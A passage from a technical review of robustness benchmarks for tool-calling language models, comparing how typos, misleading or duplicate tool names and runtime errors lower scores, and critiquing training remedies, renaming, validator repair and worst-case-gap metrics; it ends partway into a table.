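In the table below, the loss is a model's score on the 199 clean tasks minus its score with the noise, averaged over the 21 models. The averages by kind and the case counts are recalculated from the published scores.

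| Group | Kind of noise | Cases per kind | Average loss, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording | Typing errors in the request | 199 | 7.7 |
| Wording | Rephrased request | 199 | 2.1 |
| Wording | Rephrased parameter descriptions | 199 | 0.7 |
| Wording | Rephrased tool descriptions | 199 | 0.3 |
| Candidates | Duplicate names (five kinds) | 125–133 | 17.0 |
| Candidates | Similar tools | 199 | 8.5 |
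| Metadata | Misleading suffix (two kinds) | 102 | 35.7 |
| Metadata | Neutral suffix (two kinds) | 102 | 25.7 |
| Metadata | Abbreviated name (two kinds) | 144 | 55.2 |
| Runtime | Unreadable response | 199 | 14.3 |
| Runtime | Timeout | 199 | 15.0 |
| Runtime | Server error | 199 | 23.3 |
| Runtime | Unexpected format | 199 | 30.5 |
| Runtime | Rate limit | 199 | 43.4 |
| Runtime | Failed login | 199 | 49.0 |

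As a group, the wording changes lowered every model's score by less than 5 points. Changes to the candidates lowered most models' scores by 10 to 20 points. Misleading metadata lowered scores by about 40 points on average, and runtime errors by about 30.

The low average for wording obscures the effect of typing errors, which lowered individual models' scores by 3 to 13 points. Some of these errors probably affected the values a model had to send. The team told gpt-4o-mini to leave names alone, but in one case it changed a patient's name to "Jonh" and the doctor's to "Dr. Smmith". If a model copies such a name exactly, its answer may not match the answer key.

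The losses for duplicate names and metadata are less certain than the others because these tests leave out all the ToolEyes tasks and some of the rest. The clean scores come from a larger set of tasks, which may differ in difficulty. MUA-RL-32B, an open model trained to use tools, scored 74.0% with one kind of duplicate and 68.3% on the clean tasks. The team suggests that the extra tools helped large models tell the candidates apart, but the smaller set may be easier, or the difference may be chance. If the smaller set is easier, the other models lost more to duplicate names than the table shows. Clean scores on that set would show whether it is easier.

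Comparing the two types of suffix avoids the problem, because both have the same number of cases and differ mainly in the name. The misleading word lowered scores by about 10 points more than the neutral number, a fairly direct estimate of the harm from false information in a name. The effect varied widely. In the cost version, Qwen3-32B scored 34.3% with the misleading suffix and 63.7% with the neutral one. Across both versions, o4-mini scored 58.8% with misleading suffixes and 56.4% with neutral ones, so the false hint did not measurably lower its score.

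Models did worst in the metadata group on abbreviated names, where most got fewer than one case in five right. Much of this loss may come from the answer key rejecting a tool that would have worked. Without the abbreviated kinds, the group's average loss falls from 41 points to about 31, which is still larger than the loss for duplicate names or similar tools.

Two of the runtime errors, rate limits and failed logins, raise a similar problem. After the first call fails, the model gets another turn and scores only if it makes the correct call again. Retrying is sensible after a timeout, but if the login details are invalid or expired, the same call will usually fail again, and after a rate limit the model should wait. A model that explains the problem to the user instead gets zero. o4-mini scored 62.3% after a timeout and 66.8% after an unreadable response, but only 7.0% after a rate limit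 and 9.5% after a failed login. Its low scores may reflect good judgement about when to retry. Without these two errors, the average loss for the runtime group falls from 29 points to 21.

Larger models did better on the clean tasks but not reliably better under noise. LoopTool-32B scored 77.9% on the clean tasks, against 71.4% for the 8-billion-weight version, but scored slightly lower with misleading metadata (27.0% against 28.4%) and runtime errors (38.3% against 41.8%). Among the general-purpose Qwen3 models, the 32-billion version scored 12 points higher than the 8-billion one with misleading metadata and the same with runtime errors. The tests covered only a few model families and no open model above 32 billion weights, so the results are weak evidence about much larger systems.

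### Rephrased requests and longer tool lists

Rabinovich and Anaby-Tavor of IBM Research tested the effects of two things that a developer can't easily control: how users word their requests and how many similar tools are on the list. They took 200 tasks from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a widely used benchmark, and had a language model rephrase each request. A check of 50 rephrased requests found none whose meaning had changed, but the scores of nine models fell by 8% to 19% of their original values.

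The pair attribute most of this fall to the scoring method. In one task, the original request asked about the humidity in "Miami,Florida", and the answer key accepted "Miami", "Miami, Florida" or "FL". The rephrased request said "Miami,FL", so models sent "Miami, FL", which was not on the list. Wrong values accounted for 70% to 90% of the errors.

The results from *AgentRobustBench* support this explanation. Its instructions for rephrasing forbade any change to places, people, numbers or dates, and its models scored only 2.1 points lower on average when requests were rephrased. In the IBM test, where many of the changes affected place names and similar details, scores fell by 7 to 17.5 points. The models and tasks also differed, so the comparison isn't exact, but it suggests that models cope well with new wording as long as the expected values stay the same.

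For the second test, the pair generated tools related to the correct one and removed any that did the same job as it. The average list grew from 2.7 tools to 5.6, still shorter than a typical RoTBench list. Scores fell by 1% to 8%. Qwen2.5-72B had a net loss of only two tasks out of 200, a difference that chance could easily explain, while the smaller Granite3.1-8B lost 15. Because every model's score fell, a small real effect is likely.

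The errors included wrong tools and wrong values. In one example, a user asked where Manchester United ranked in the Premier League. With the longer list, a model called a tool that returned the whole league table instead of the tool for a single team. Strict scoring counts this as a failure, although the model could have read the answer from the table on its next turn.

The results for Claude 3.5 Haiku are unreliable. Its scores are identical to GPT-4o mini's in all three conditions, but its listed percentage drops are different and don't match those scores, while GPT-4o mini's do. Leaving out Haiku doesn't change either range.

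### Noise across whole conversations

Each of these tests ends after one or two calls, but a real agent may make dozens in one conversation. *AgentNoiseBench* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) adds noise throughout longer tasks and tests 24 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The tasks come from two benchmarks of simulated customer conversations, τ²-Bench and VitaBench, and two sets of questions that require several searches.

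The noise comes from the user or from the tools' results. A user may be vague, contradictory or repetitive, may go off topic, or may ask for something just beyond the rules. A result may be an error message, or may be incomplete, wrong, misleading or padded with irrelevant data. None of the noise affects tool names or descriptions.

Wang, Chen and colleagues chose these types of noise from a large collection of interaction logs because they were both common and harmful. The types are realistic, but the individual examples are deliberately difficult. A language model generated the noise from a prompt that the team repeatedly revised to reduce the performance of a strong reference model, such as OpenAI's o3, as much as possible while keeping each task solvable. The results therefore reflect performance under attack more closely than performance in ordinary use.

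The solvability rule is also hard to apply. In one published example, a traveller with an economy ticket may bring one suitcase, but the noisy result lists a first-class ticket and an allowance of three. Nothing in the result reveals the mistake, so the model could detect it only by checking another source.

On average, noise reduced scores by 20.8% of their clean values. The table shows mean scores for the two conversation benchmarks, recalculated from the published results with separate entries for models run with and without reasoning.

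| Benchmark | Clean | Noise from the user | Noise in tool results |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-Bench | 63.6% | 56.5% | 41.8% |
| VitaBench | 41.4% | 33.5% | 31.8% |

The team concluded that models are much more sensitive to noise from tools than to noise from users. The gap is large on τ²-Bench but less than two points on VitaBench, so it may depend on the tasks. A model can often guess what a vague user means, but it can't reconstruct a missing fact in the same way.

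The team also reports that reasoning did little for robustness, because models sometimes treated noise as a meaningful clue and built an argument around it. The team based this conclusion on relative losses across different sets of models. Of the seven models with results both with and without reasoning, five scored higher with it on τ²-Bench with noisy tool results, and the two Gemini 2.5 models scored the same. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 57% with reasoning and 48% without. Reasoning therefore seems to have helped under noise, at least on those tasks.

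Noise in the middle of a task harmed most models' performance more than noise at the beginning or end, a difference that a test of the first call alone would miss. The team suggests that a model is still cautious at the start and has few choices left at the end, while in the middle it acts more confidently on what it has already learned.

The breakdown by type of noise is less trustworthy. For all 16 models in the airline tables, the scores for vague requests and for misleading tool results differ by at most 0.1 points, although these are separate experiments. In one of the search tests, GPT-3.5-turbo and two DeepSeek models have identical scores in all six conditions. Coincidence is very unlikely, so some figures were probably duplicated. The overall averages may be sound, but these tables aren't reliable enough to rank the types of noise.

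### How often the faults occur

An issue report is good evidence that a fault has happened at least once, but it does not show how often the fault occurs. Issue trackers also overrepresent faults that people notice. Users soon complain about a frozen program but may never find out that an agent chose the slower of two similar tools. Developers can correct a misspelled tool name without reporting it, so the absence of such names from the 22 kinds of fault is only weak evidence that they are rare.

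A fault that causes a large loss in a benchmark may matter less than one that causes a small loss if it occurs less often. Suppose that typing errors appear in one request in ten and lower success by 8 points, while a duplicate with an abbreviated name appears in one in a thousand and lowers it by 55. Across all requests, the typing errors would lower success by 0.8 points and the abbreviated names by 0.055. The overall noisy score in AgentRobustBench is not weighted by how often each fault occurs in use. Runtime errors make up about a third of its cases because the team chose six kinds and applied each to every task.

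Interaction logs could provide the missing data on how often each type of noise occurs. Wang, Chen and colleagues counted these occurrences but published only the types they selected, not the counts.

Random noise in graded amounts can show how much a model depends on a tool's name and at what strength of noise the model starts to fail. The suites based on reported faults mostly test each kind of fault at only one strength, so they usually cannot show whether a second duplicate tool would do more damage than the first.

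*AgentRobustBench* includes one small experiment in which a 3-billion-weight model recovered in 47.7% of cases when a timeout happened once, but in only 14.6% when the timeout could recur up to three times. Real outages often last longer than one call, so the main test probably overestimates how well this model would cope with them.

RoTBench adds no noise to the user's request, never lists two tools with the same name and returns no errors for the model to handle. A model could therefore do well on all five levels of the benchmark and still stop after the first timeout.

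Both approaches involve one common failure, in which models call tools that do not exist. The AgentRobustBench team found reports of this in real use while looking for evidence, but left it for a future version. Misspelled names in RoTBench may be artificial, but they provoke the same error, as in the "predict_age" example.

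## Training, renaming and repair as tests of the cause

Noise in tool names lowers a model's score, but the score alone doesn't show the cause. The model may be unable to work out what a tool does from its description. It may understand the description but still follow the name when the two disagree. Or it may choose the right tool but write a more familiar name instead of the listed one. A different remedy should work for each cause, so testing remedies also provides evidence about the cause. That evidence is indirect, because a remedy can help for reasons unrelated to the original fault.

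### Training on noisy examples

Ye and colleagues published a training method, RoTTuning, together with RoTBench. It has four steps.

1. New requests: the team showed GPT-4 some of the tools and a few sample requests, starting from RoTBench's own 105, and asked for more. After discarding those that overlapped too much with the samples, the team had 4,077.
2. Clean examples: GPT-4 worked through the requests with properly named tools, taking up to nine turns for each. Every turn became a separate training example, which gave 12,247.
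3. Noisy copies: the team corrupted 3,000 examples at each of the Slight, Medium and Heavy levels and 1,500 at the Union level, for a total of 22,747.
4. Training: the team trained Meta's LLaMA-2-7B on all the examples five times over. It used LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones alone.

The team called the resulting model RoTLLaMA. They also trained one version on the clean examples alone and four versions that each included noisy examples from a single level. The table shows the percentage of cases in which each version chose the correct tool.

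| Test environment | Clean examples only | Slight added | Medium added | Heavy added | Union added | All four added (RoTLLaMA) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 74.29 | 70.48 | 72.38 | 75.24 | 71.43 | 76.19 |
| Slight | 65.24 | 71.90 | 62.38 | 69.05 | 64.29 | 72.38 |
| Medium | 61.90 | 68.57 | 65.71 | 70.95 | 66.67 | 70.48 |
| Heavy | 50.48 | 51.90 | 49.52 | 60.48 | 55.24 | 65.24 |
| Union | 40.00 | 53.33 | 51.43 | 53.33 | 55.24 | 63.81 |

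Noisy training helped most under the heaviest noise. Content filling rose from 10.48% to 28.10% in Heavy but fell from 45.71% to 42.86% in Clean, a drop of three cases. A rough estimate from the tool-selection scores, using the same method as for GPT-4 earlier, is that the model chose the correct tool in about 27% of cases with shuffled names after clean training and 54% after noisy training, compared with about 40% for GPT-4. Even a small model can therefore learn to use a tool's description when it contradicts the tool's name.

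Two features of the design favor the method. The training requests were developed from the test requests and used the same collection of tools, so RoTLLaMA may have learned those tools' descriptions. It was also trained on nearly twice as many examples as the version it is compared with.

Ye and colleagues report an average improvement of 16.10 points, but they measured it by removing both LoRA and the noisy examples. Averaged over the five environments, the noisy examples alone added 11.2 points for tool selection and 7.8 for content filling. Removing only LoRA lowered the scores slightly and hardly changed their spread. The team also describes RoTLLaMA as more stable than GPT-4, based on a worst-case gap.

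The versions trained on a single level provide the best evidence about the cause. The team reports that they also improved in the environments they were not trained on, and calls this strong generalization. For tool selection, scores rose in 10 of the 16 combinations of a training level and a different test environment, and fell in the other six. In Heavy, adding Slight examples to the training gained three cases out of 210, adding Medium examples lost two, and adding Heavy examples gained 21. Content filling shows the same pattern. The version trained on clean examples got 22 Heavy calls completely right, compared with 27 after Slight training, 22 after Medium and 52 after Heavy.

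Part of that last gain came from the model learning from Heavy examples to fill in added parameters, which is unrelated to misleading names. But tool selection, which doesn't depend on those parameters, also improved.

Training carried over better in the other direction, from Heavy noise to the lighter levels. Heavy examples raised the Medium score by nine points, more than Medium examples did, and the Slight score by about four. A model that has learned not to rely on names can apparently cope with meaningless ones, but training on meaningless names did not prepare it for false ones.

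Across all five environments, RoTLLaMA also called just 3 tools that didn't exist, compared with 23 for GPT-4. The paper gives no count for the version trained without noisy examples, so the low count may come from ordinary training with these tools.

### Meaningless names and false names

In *Hammer*, Lin, Wen and colleagues (2024) also trained with meaningless names, on a larger scale. They first tested whether specialised tool-calling models depend on names. They replaced every function and parameter name in the Seal-Tools benchmark with a random string and ran xLAM-1B-fc, a small model from Salesforce, on the result. The model's score dropped sharply, even though the descriptions still contained everything needed to make the right call.

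The team's own Hammer models dropped much less. During training, the team replaced the names on each tool list with random strings and changed the answers to match. It also randomised the parameters' default values and moved them into the descriptions. A model couldn't get these examples right by remembering what a function with a given name usually does.

A smaller experiment shows why ordinary training encourages dependence on names. The team trained a model with 1.5 billion weights on Seal-Tools and varied the share of examples with random names. A larger share slowed learning on Seal-Tools but improved results on API-Bank, a different benchmark. Names are a useful shortcut when the test follows the same conventions as the training data, so rewarding only correct answers does little to reduce the model's reliance on them.

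Lin and colleagues also applied their method to the DeepSeek-Coder model that Salesforce had used for xLAM-7B, with the same main training set. The new version averaged 74.9 out of 100 for complete calls on five tests, compared with 67.7 for xLAM-7B. The biggest difference was on the Nexus Raven test, where it scored 93.8 against 54.1 for choosing functions. It did worse on the easier part of API-Bank, at 83.5 against 90.1. Besides using random names, the team added 7,500 examples in which no function suited the request, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the names.

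None of these tests gives a tool another tool's name. They show that a model can learn to use tools without informative names, which is easier than ignoring a misleading name.

*Deneb-Vritra* (Khan, P and Shaik, 2026) tested the two abilities separately. The team used Laya, a model with 421 million weights that doesn't call tools. It reads a text and a question and picks one of several options, each with a name and a description. For 951 questions, the team moved every name to the next option's description and counted how often Laya chose the wrong option by following the name. They then compared versions of Laya with different training.

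| Training examples | Followed the moved name | Correct with the original names |
|---|---|---|
| None added (released version) | 52.7% | 69.9% |
| Original names | 58.8% | 86.4% |
| Original names, plus copies with neutral names | 51.6% | 85.7% |
| Original names, plus copies with names moved to other descriptions | 6.8% | 88.0% |
| Original names, plus both kinds of copy | 10.9% | 87.5% |

Training with neutral names, such as letters, numbers and random strings, made no clear difference. The error rate was 51.6%, within the 47.8% to 58.8% range from repeated training runs with the original names. Training with moved names nearly eliminated the error. This matches the RoTBench results, where Heavy examples helped with shuffled names but Medium examples did not.

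This is probably because a neutral name never conflicts with its description. A model can learn to read the description when the name is uninformative and still follow the name whenever it means something. Training penalizes following the name only when the name is false.

Hammer's training may still work against false names. Khan and colleagues kept all the original examples and added renamed copies, so most names the model saw were still reliable. Lin and colleagues could give every tool in an example a random name, leaving the model no meaningful names to rely on. Running Hammer on RoTBench's Heavy environment would show whether that is enough to help it withstand false names.

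The Laya results also count against the idea that models follow names because they can't understand descriptions. The version trained on original names lost only 1.2 points when the team replaced the names with letters, and 2.6 points when the team deleted the descriptions instead. The model did nearly as well with either one alone, so ordinary test questions couldn't show which it was using.

In layers 14 to 17 of the network's 28, the team then blocked the connections that carry information from an option's name to the point where the model scores that option. On a sample of 320 questions, the version trained on original names then followed the moved name in 16.2% of cases, down from 66.9%, and its accuracy with the original names hardly changed. In the version trained on both kinds of copy, blocking the connections from the descriptions raised the error from 11.2% to 55.9%. That version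 still used the names, but the descriptions normally outweighed them.

The new behavior carried over only partly to unfamiliar options. A version trained on two of the four option sets had an error rate of 9.2% on those sets and 27.3% on the other two. With ordinary training, the error rate on the unfamiliar sets was 68.2%.

Laya is very different from an agent. It never writes a name, so it can't make copying errors, and all the questions are synthetic. The agreement between its result and RoTTuning's matters more than either result alone, because the two experiments used very different models and tasks.

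### Training on misleading metadata

*AgentRobustBench* trained a tool-calling model on 16 of its 22 kinds of noise, including names that suggest the wrong cost or speed. It left out the six runtime errors. The training used ToolRL, an existing reinforcement learning recipe in which the model makes its own attempts and training favours those with the right tool name and parameters. *AgentRobustBench* kept ToolRL's starting model, Qwen2.5-3B, but replaced the 4,000 clean examples with noisy ones. It called the method ToolRL-DR, for domain randomization, a robotics term for training under deliberately varied conditions.

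The table shows how many points each version lost from its clean score.

| Group of noise | Clean training | Half noisy | All noisy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording | 2.0 | 4.9 | 0.9 |
| Candidates | 14.3 | 15.2 | 14.7 |
| Misleading metadata | 45.0 | 36.4 | 33.1 |
| Runtime errors (not in training) | 31.5 | 23.2 | 23.1 |

Clean accuracy stayed at about 64%, while the loss from misleading metadata shrank by 11.9 points, roughly a quarter. This again suggests that training on examples with misleading names teaches a model to resist them. In a further test, a model trained only on noise in the wording and the candidates got 23.0% of the metadata cases right, up from 18.8% with clean training. The score was 30.3% when the same number of examples included misleading metadata, so most of the improvement required training on that kind of noise.

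Some of the gain may arise because the answer key requires tools with abbreviated names. Training included such cases, so the model could have learned to choose abbreviated names without using the descriptions any better.

The team reports a dose response, with smaller losses as the share of noisy examples grows. The metadata row follows this pattern, but the difference between the half-noisy and all-noisy versions is well within the margin of error. In the wording row, the half-noisy version did worst, which doesn't fit the pattern.

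The improvement on runtime errors surprised the team because the model had never seen one in training. The failures suggest that the model had become more persistent. With clean training, it failed 808 of the 1,194 runtime cases, and in 380 of those failures it gave up without making another call. With noisy training, it failed 702 and gave up in about 240, while the number of wrong calls rose from 428 to about 462. The benchmark rewards persistence even after a failed login, so this gain is weak evidence that the model understands tools better.

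Training on noisy examples did not improve results on duplicate names or similar tools, even though the examples included both. The team suggests that model size sets the limit, but it tested only one size, so this remains a guess.

### Renaming the tools

Lee and colleagues changed the tool names to suit the model rather than training the model to handle the names it is given. Their method, PA-Tool, is based on the idea that a model will often produce the same name for a tool if it saw similar names many times during training.

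The model reads a tool's description and suggests a name 32 times, with some randomness. For each suggestion, a program counts how many of the others are close to it in spelling:

```
score(i) = number of other suggestions j with edits(i, j) ≤ 0.2 × L
```

Here edits(i, j) is the number of single-character changes needed to turn one name into the other, and L is the length of the longest suggestion. If L is 20, two names count as close when they differ by at most four changes. The suggestion with the highest score becomes the tool's new name. Parameters get new names the same way, and all descriptions stay the same.

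RoTBench's Clean names already describe what the tools do, so any gain in the Clean setting must come from something other than removing false or meaningless names. The table shows tool-selection scores on the first call. In the last two columns, the model is restricted to writing tool names that are on the list.

| Model | Original names | New names | Original names, restricted | New names, restricted |
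|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 12.4% | 18.1% | 65.7% | 61.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 49.5% | 55.2% | 78.1% | 76.2% |
| Llama 3.2-3B | 56.2% | 62.9% | 62.9% | 68.6% |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 58.1% | 68.6% | 64.8% | 63.8% |

New names helped all four models without the restriction, by 6 to 11 cases out of 105, but with it they helped one model and slightly hurt the other three. This is consistent with familiar names mainly helping a model write something valid. The parameter scores also fit this explanation, because the restriction didn't cover parameter names and the new names still improved those scores for three of the four models. Qwen2.5-3B gained the most, rising from 16.2% to 26.7%.

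But the restriction also forces the whole call into the right format, and fixing format errors probably explains most of the jump from 12.4% to 65.7%. Another test suggests that invented names are not the main problem. When a program replaced each invalid name with the closest one on the list, only Qwen2.5-3B improved on RoTBench, by two cases. Matching software may therefore help less than the "predict_age" example suggests, at least on a clean list.

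Lee and colleagues also classified the errors of Llama 3.1-8B on MetaTool, another benchmark. After renaming, invented names fell by 80%, choices of a similar tool by 24% and choices of an unrelated tool by 19%. The drop in wrong choices suggests that the new names did more than keep the model from miswriting tool names. In the longer conversations of τ-bench, the same model's invented names fell only from 115 to 98.

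Familiarity may not be the whole explanation, because the new names were often clearer. Three people with programming experience compared the old and new names of MetaTool's 199 tools. They preferred the new name in just over half of their answers and the old one in about a tenth. For example, "Figlet" became "ascii_converter", which would help almost any reader. Names that one model suggested also generally helped other models, which could be because the names were clearer or because the models had similar training data.

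Larger models gained less. GPT-4.1-mini rose from 79.1% to 82.9% on RoTBench and Gemini 2.5 Flash from 82.9% to 84.8%, while Llama 3.3-70B lost one case. Few names on a clean list are unfamiliar to such models, so there is little to fix.

### Distractor tools and repair

Chattopadhyay and colleagues measured how much harm interface drift does and tried to repair the resulting errors without training. They simulated three types of change:

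- Descriptions gained an outdated example with a parameter's old name, or some marketing language.
- Parameters got new names or a new order.
- The list gained distractors, which are extra tools with overlapping descriptions.

Their check against 11 changelog entries from Notion and Stripe, described earlier, found real counterparts for most of these changes.

The main model was Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model. The team tested each type of change separately on 300 tasks from DICE-Bench, where the details of a request are scattered through a group conversation.

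| Change | Score before | Score after | Tasks lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptions | 76.0% | 74.7% | 4 |
| Parameters | 76.7% | 76.0% | 2 |
| One distractor | 75.7% | 71.0% | 14 |
| All three | 76.3% | 71.3% | 15 |

The baseline score varied by three tasks from run to run, so the effects of new descriptions and parameter names are barely distinguishable from chance. The distractor accounts for nearly all of the drop in score. The team therefore concludes that developers should worry more about growing tool lists than about small edits to the text.

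That may be good advice for these tasks, but the comparison is uneven. Each DICE-Bench task had only one tool before the team added a distractor, so a changed description couldn't lead the model to the wrong tool. The team also didn't change any tool names. The small effect of its edits is therefore no evidence that models can ignore bad tool names when choosing among eight or nine tools.

The repair method uses an ordinary program, called a validator, to check each call before it runs.

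1. The validator looks for a tool name from the list, all the required parameters and the right structure.
2. If the call names no tool, the model sees the list again and makes a new call.
3. If the call is still invalid, the model gets the conversation, the faulty call, a summary of the tool and a list of the specific errors. It then has one chance to correct the call.

With all three types of change present, repair raised the score on DICE-Bench from 0.717 to 0.813. On 200 tasks from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, with up to three distractors and heavier editing, it raised the score from 0.580 to 0.805. It recovered 19 of the 22 DICE-Bench tasks and 33 of the 45 Berkeley tasks that the changes had caused the model to fail, and it made no correct answer wrong. About a third of the improvements on DICE-Bench, and a quarter on the Berkeley tasks, corrected errors that the model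 had also made on the original lists.

The specific error messages, rather than the second attempt alone, seem to have made most of the difference. In separate runs, repeating the same prompt gave 0.727 on DICE-Bench and 0.610 on the Berkeley tasks. Telling the model that its call was invalid and listing the tool names gave 0.753 and 0.625. Repair added 33% to 47% more text to process, and about 3.5 seconds per task on average in a timed run.

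The repair results also suggest that extra tools disrupted the writing of the call more than the choice of tool. The validator caught 20 of the 22 DICE-Bench failures and all 45 of the Berkeley failures. Most of the faulty calls were incomplete or malformed, often with no tool name. This casts doubt on the team's view that confusion between similar tools caused the damage, since a properly written call to a distractor would pass the validator.

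Another result supports the same conclusion. Without any repair, the score on the changed Berkeley tasks rose from 0.640 to 0.810 when the team put a tidy summary of the tool's name, description and required parameters at the start of the first prompt. However, the team doesn't specify whether the summary covered only the correct tool, which would have given away part of the answer.

Repair worked about as well on the larger Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, which rose from 0.635 to 0.845 on the Berkeley tasks. It did little for Llama 4 Scout, which often failed to name a tool even when asked again and improved only from 0.635 to 0.665. GPT-4o-mini solved only five fewer of the 200 tasks after the changes, and repair recovered four tasks in all.

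### Which explanations hold up

Inability to understand descriptions is the weakest of the three explanations. Laya did almost as well with letters as with real names, and RoTLLaMA learned to find many tools under false names. A few thousand noisy examples would probably not have taught models this ability if they had lacked it altogether. Very small models may still read descriptions poorly, but that can't be the main reason for the drop, because training with false names reverses it.

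For swapped and misleading names, the best explanation is that the model gives the name too much weight. In three separate experiments, the most effective training examples were those with wrong names. Examining Laya's network provided direct evidence that the name and the description compete, and that the name usually has more influence until training strengthens the description. This explanation also accounts for why neutral names did not help Laya, which a general lack of practice with odd names would not explain.

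Misspelled names involve a different fault, in which the model changes text it should copy. The evidence for this is less clear-cut. RoTBench's examples of corrected names are the clearest. PA-Tool's results are consistent with this fault, but clearer names and fewer format errors could explain part of its gains. The alias test in ToolRobustBench doesn't separate the explanations, because a clear alias makes a tool easier both to recognise and to name.

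A validator catches miscopied tool names, and restricting the model to listed names prevents them. Neither stops a well-formed call to a tool with a misleading name. To fix that, a developer has to correct the name or use a model that gives more weight to tool descriptions.

Nearly all of this evidence comes from models with fewer than 10 billion weights. GPT-4o and the larger Qwen models also lost about 20 points in RoTBench's Heavy environment, which suggests they share the tendency to follow false names. Nobody has yet tested whether the same training would remove this tendency from models that large.

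## Why the worst-case gap misranks models

Ye and colleagues describe RoTLLaMA, the small model they trained on noisy tool lists, as much steadier than GPT-4. They cite the "extreme performance difference", a worst-case gap between a model's best or clean score and its worst. A smaller gap is supposed to mean a more robust model. They report gaps of 12.38 points for RoTLLaMA and 21.90 for GPT-4 in tool selection, 16.19 and 20.95 in parameter identification, and 14.76 and 20.95 in content filling.

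### Two measures in one comparison

There are two ways to calculate a worst-case gap:

```
Drop from Clean = Clean score − lowest score in any noisy environment
Range           = highest score in any environment − lowest score in any environment
```

The two gaps are equal if a model does best in Clean, as RoTLLaMA did. GPT-4 did best in Medium at all three stages, so its two gaps differ. The last two columns of the table are recalculated from the published scores.

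| Stage | RoTLLaMA, either measure | GPT-4, as published | GPT-4, drop from Clean | GPT-4, range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool selection | 12.38 | 21.90 | 21.90 | 26.19 |
| Parameter identification | 16.19 | 20.95 | 19.52 | 20.95 |
| Content filling | 14.76 | 20.95 | 14.76 | 20.95 |

For GPT-4, the published tool-selection figure is a drop from Clean, while the figures for the other two stages are ranges. Ye and colleagues don't mention the switch. It was probably an oversight, because using the range throughout would have increased RoTLLaMA's lead in tool selection.

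GPT-4 and RoTLLaMA tie in content filling when measured by their drop from Clean. The published difference of about six points exists only because GPT-4 got 46.19% of calls completely right in Medium, compared with 40.00% in Clean. A measure of robustness should not improve when a model makes more mistakes, but GPT-4's range would have fallen to 14.76, the same as RoTLLaMA's, if it had got 13 fewer calls right in Medium.

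At the same stage, GPT-4 got 299 of the 840 calls completely right and RoTLLaMA got 282. RoTLLaMA was ahead by three calls in Clean, one in Slight and six in Heavy, while GPT-4 was ahead by two in Union and 25 in Medium. Ranking the models by range counts GPT-4's large lead in Medium against it.

Another reported gap doesn't match the paper's scores under either definition. The team also applied its noisy training to ToolLLaMA and reports a tool-selection gap of 12.33 points for the resulting model. That model scored 69.52% in Clean, 70.95% in Medium and 56.19% in Union, so its drop from Clean to Union is 13.33 points and its range is at least 14.76.

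### Weak models have less to lose

A model that gets 2% of calls right on a clean list can lose at most two percentage points. Low scores therefore limit the gap, which is called a floor effect. The table below shows this effect for tool selection. The gaps and percentages in the last three columns are recalculated.

| Model | Clean | Lowest noisy score | Drop from Clean | Range | Drop as a share of Clean |
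|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoTLLaMA | 76.19% | 63.81% | 12.38 | 12.38 | 16% |
| NexusRaven-13B-v1 | 55.24% | 42.86% | 12.38 | 12.38 | 22% |
| NexusRaven-13B-v2 | 73.33% | 56.19% | 17.14 | 20.00 | 23% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 75.24% | 53.33% | 21.90 | 21.90 | 29% |
| GPT-4 | 80.00% | 58.10% | 21.90 | 26.19 | 27% |
| ToolLLaMA-2-7B-v1 | 66.67% | 43.33% | 23.33 | 23.33 | 35% |
| ToolLLaMA-2-7B-v2 | 70.48% | 43.81% | 26.67 | 26.67 | 38% |

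Ranking the seven models from smallest gap to largest puts NexusRaven-13B-v1 and RoTLLaMA joint first and GPT-4 sixth. But NexusRaven-13B-v1's Clean score is 21 points lower than RoTLLaMA's, and its worst score is the lowest of the seven. GPT-4 found the correct tool more often in its worst environment (58.10%) than NexusRaven-13B-v1 did in its best (55.24%), so a developer would do better with GPT-4 at every noise level.

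The problem is more extreme in content filling. NexusRaven-13B-v1 has by far the smallest range, 2.38 points, because it almost never got a whole call right. Five of the other six models drop either 14.29 or 14.76 points from Clean, so the measure hardly distinguishes them. Yet their lowest scores run from 14.29% to 28.10%, so one of them got about twice as many calls right as another in its worst environment.

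Dividing the drop by the Clean score partly corrects this. NexusRaven-13B-v1 then loses 50% of its content-filling score and RoTLLaMA loses 34%, which reverses their order. But relative drops become unstable when scores are very low. NexusRaven's 50% loss comes from two correct calls out of 105 in Clean and two out of 210 in Heavy. One more correct call in Heavy would have cut the loss to 25%.

The choice between points and proportions also affects the standard deviation, which uses all five scores instead of just two. Measured in points, GPT-4's scores varied more on the third call than on the first, but they varied slightly less relative to their average. The standard deviation also penalises unusually good results. On the first call, GPT-4's high score in Medium contributed 43% of the total squared deviation, slightly more than its low score in Heavy.

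Newer models show the floor effect too. In the 2025 runs by Ye, Jiang and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4 had its lowest score in Clean, so its drop from Clean is −1.90 points, which would make the model look immune to noise. GPT-4o has a drop of 20.95 points, but its lowest score was nearly 20 points above Claude Sonnet 4's highest.

*AgentRobustBench* also reports drops, but it averages them over each group of noise instead of taking the worst result. The floor effect remains, as two of its 21 models show.

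| Measure | LoopTool-32B | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Clean score | 77.9% | 51.8% |
| Loss from misleading metadata, in points | 50.9 | 37.2 |
| Score with misleading metadata | 27.0% | 14.5% |
| Loss from runtime errors, in points | 39.6 | 17.4 |
| Score with runtime errors | 38.3% | 34.3% |
| Score over all noisy cases | 50.8% | 34.1% |

LoopTool-32B lost more points to misleading metadata than any other model, but it had the fourth-best score over all noisy cases. It ranked 12th with misleading metadata alone, which shows a real weakness but is far from the worst result. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct scored lowest with misleading metadata, even though its loss was the seventh smallest. The Llama model also had the smallest loss from runtime errors, but still scored below LoopTool-32B on them.

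### The baseline can change the result

A drop in score depends as much on the clean score as on the noisy one. *ToolRobustBench* has a separate clean run for each family of noise, but subtracts every noisy score from the average of the four clean scores. This choice matters a great deal for deepseek-v4-flash, a smaller model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, because its clean scores differ widely. It solved all 48 tasks in the clean run for interface noise, 47 in each of the runs for user requests and runtime reports, and 36 in the run for returned output. Its average clean score is 92.7%.

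The losses in the table below are recalculations, in percentage points.

| Family of noise | Clean score in the same family | Mean noisy score | Loss from the average clean score | Loss from the family's own clean score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
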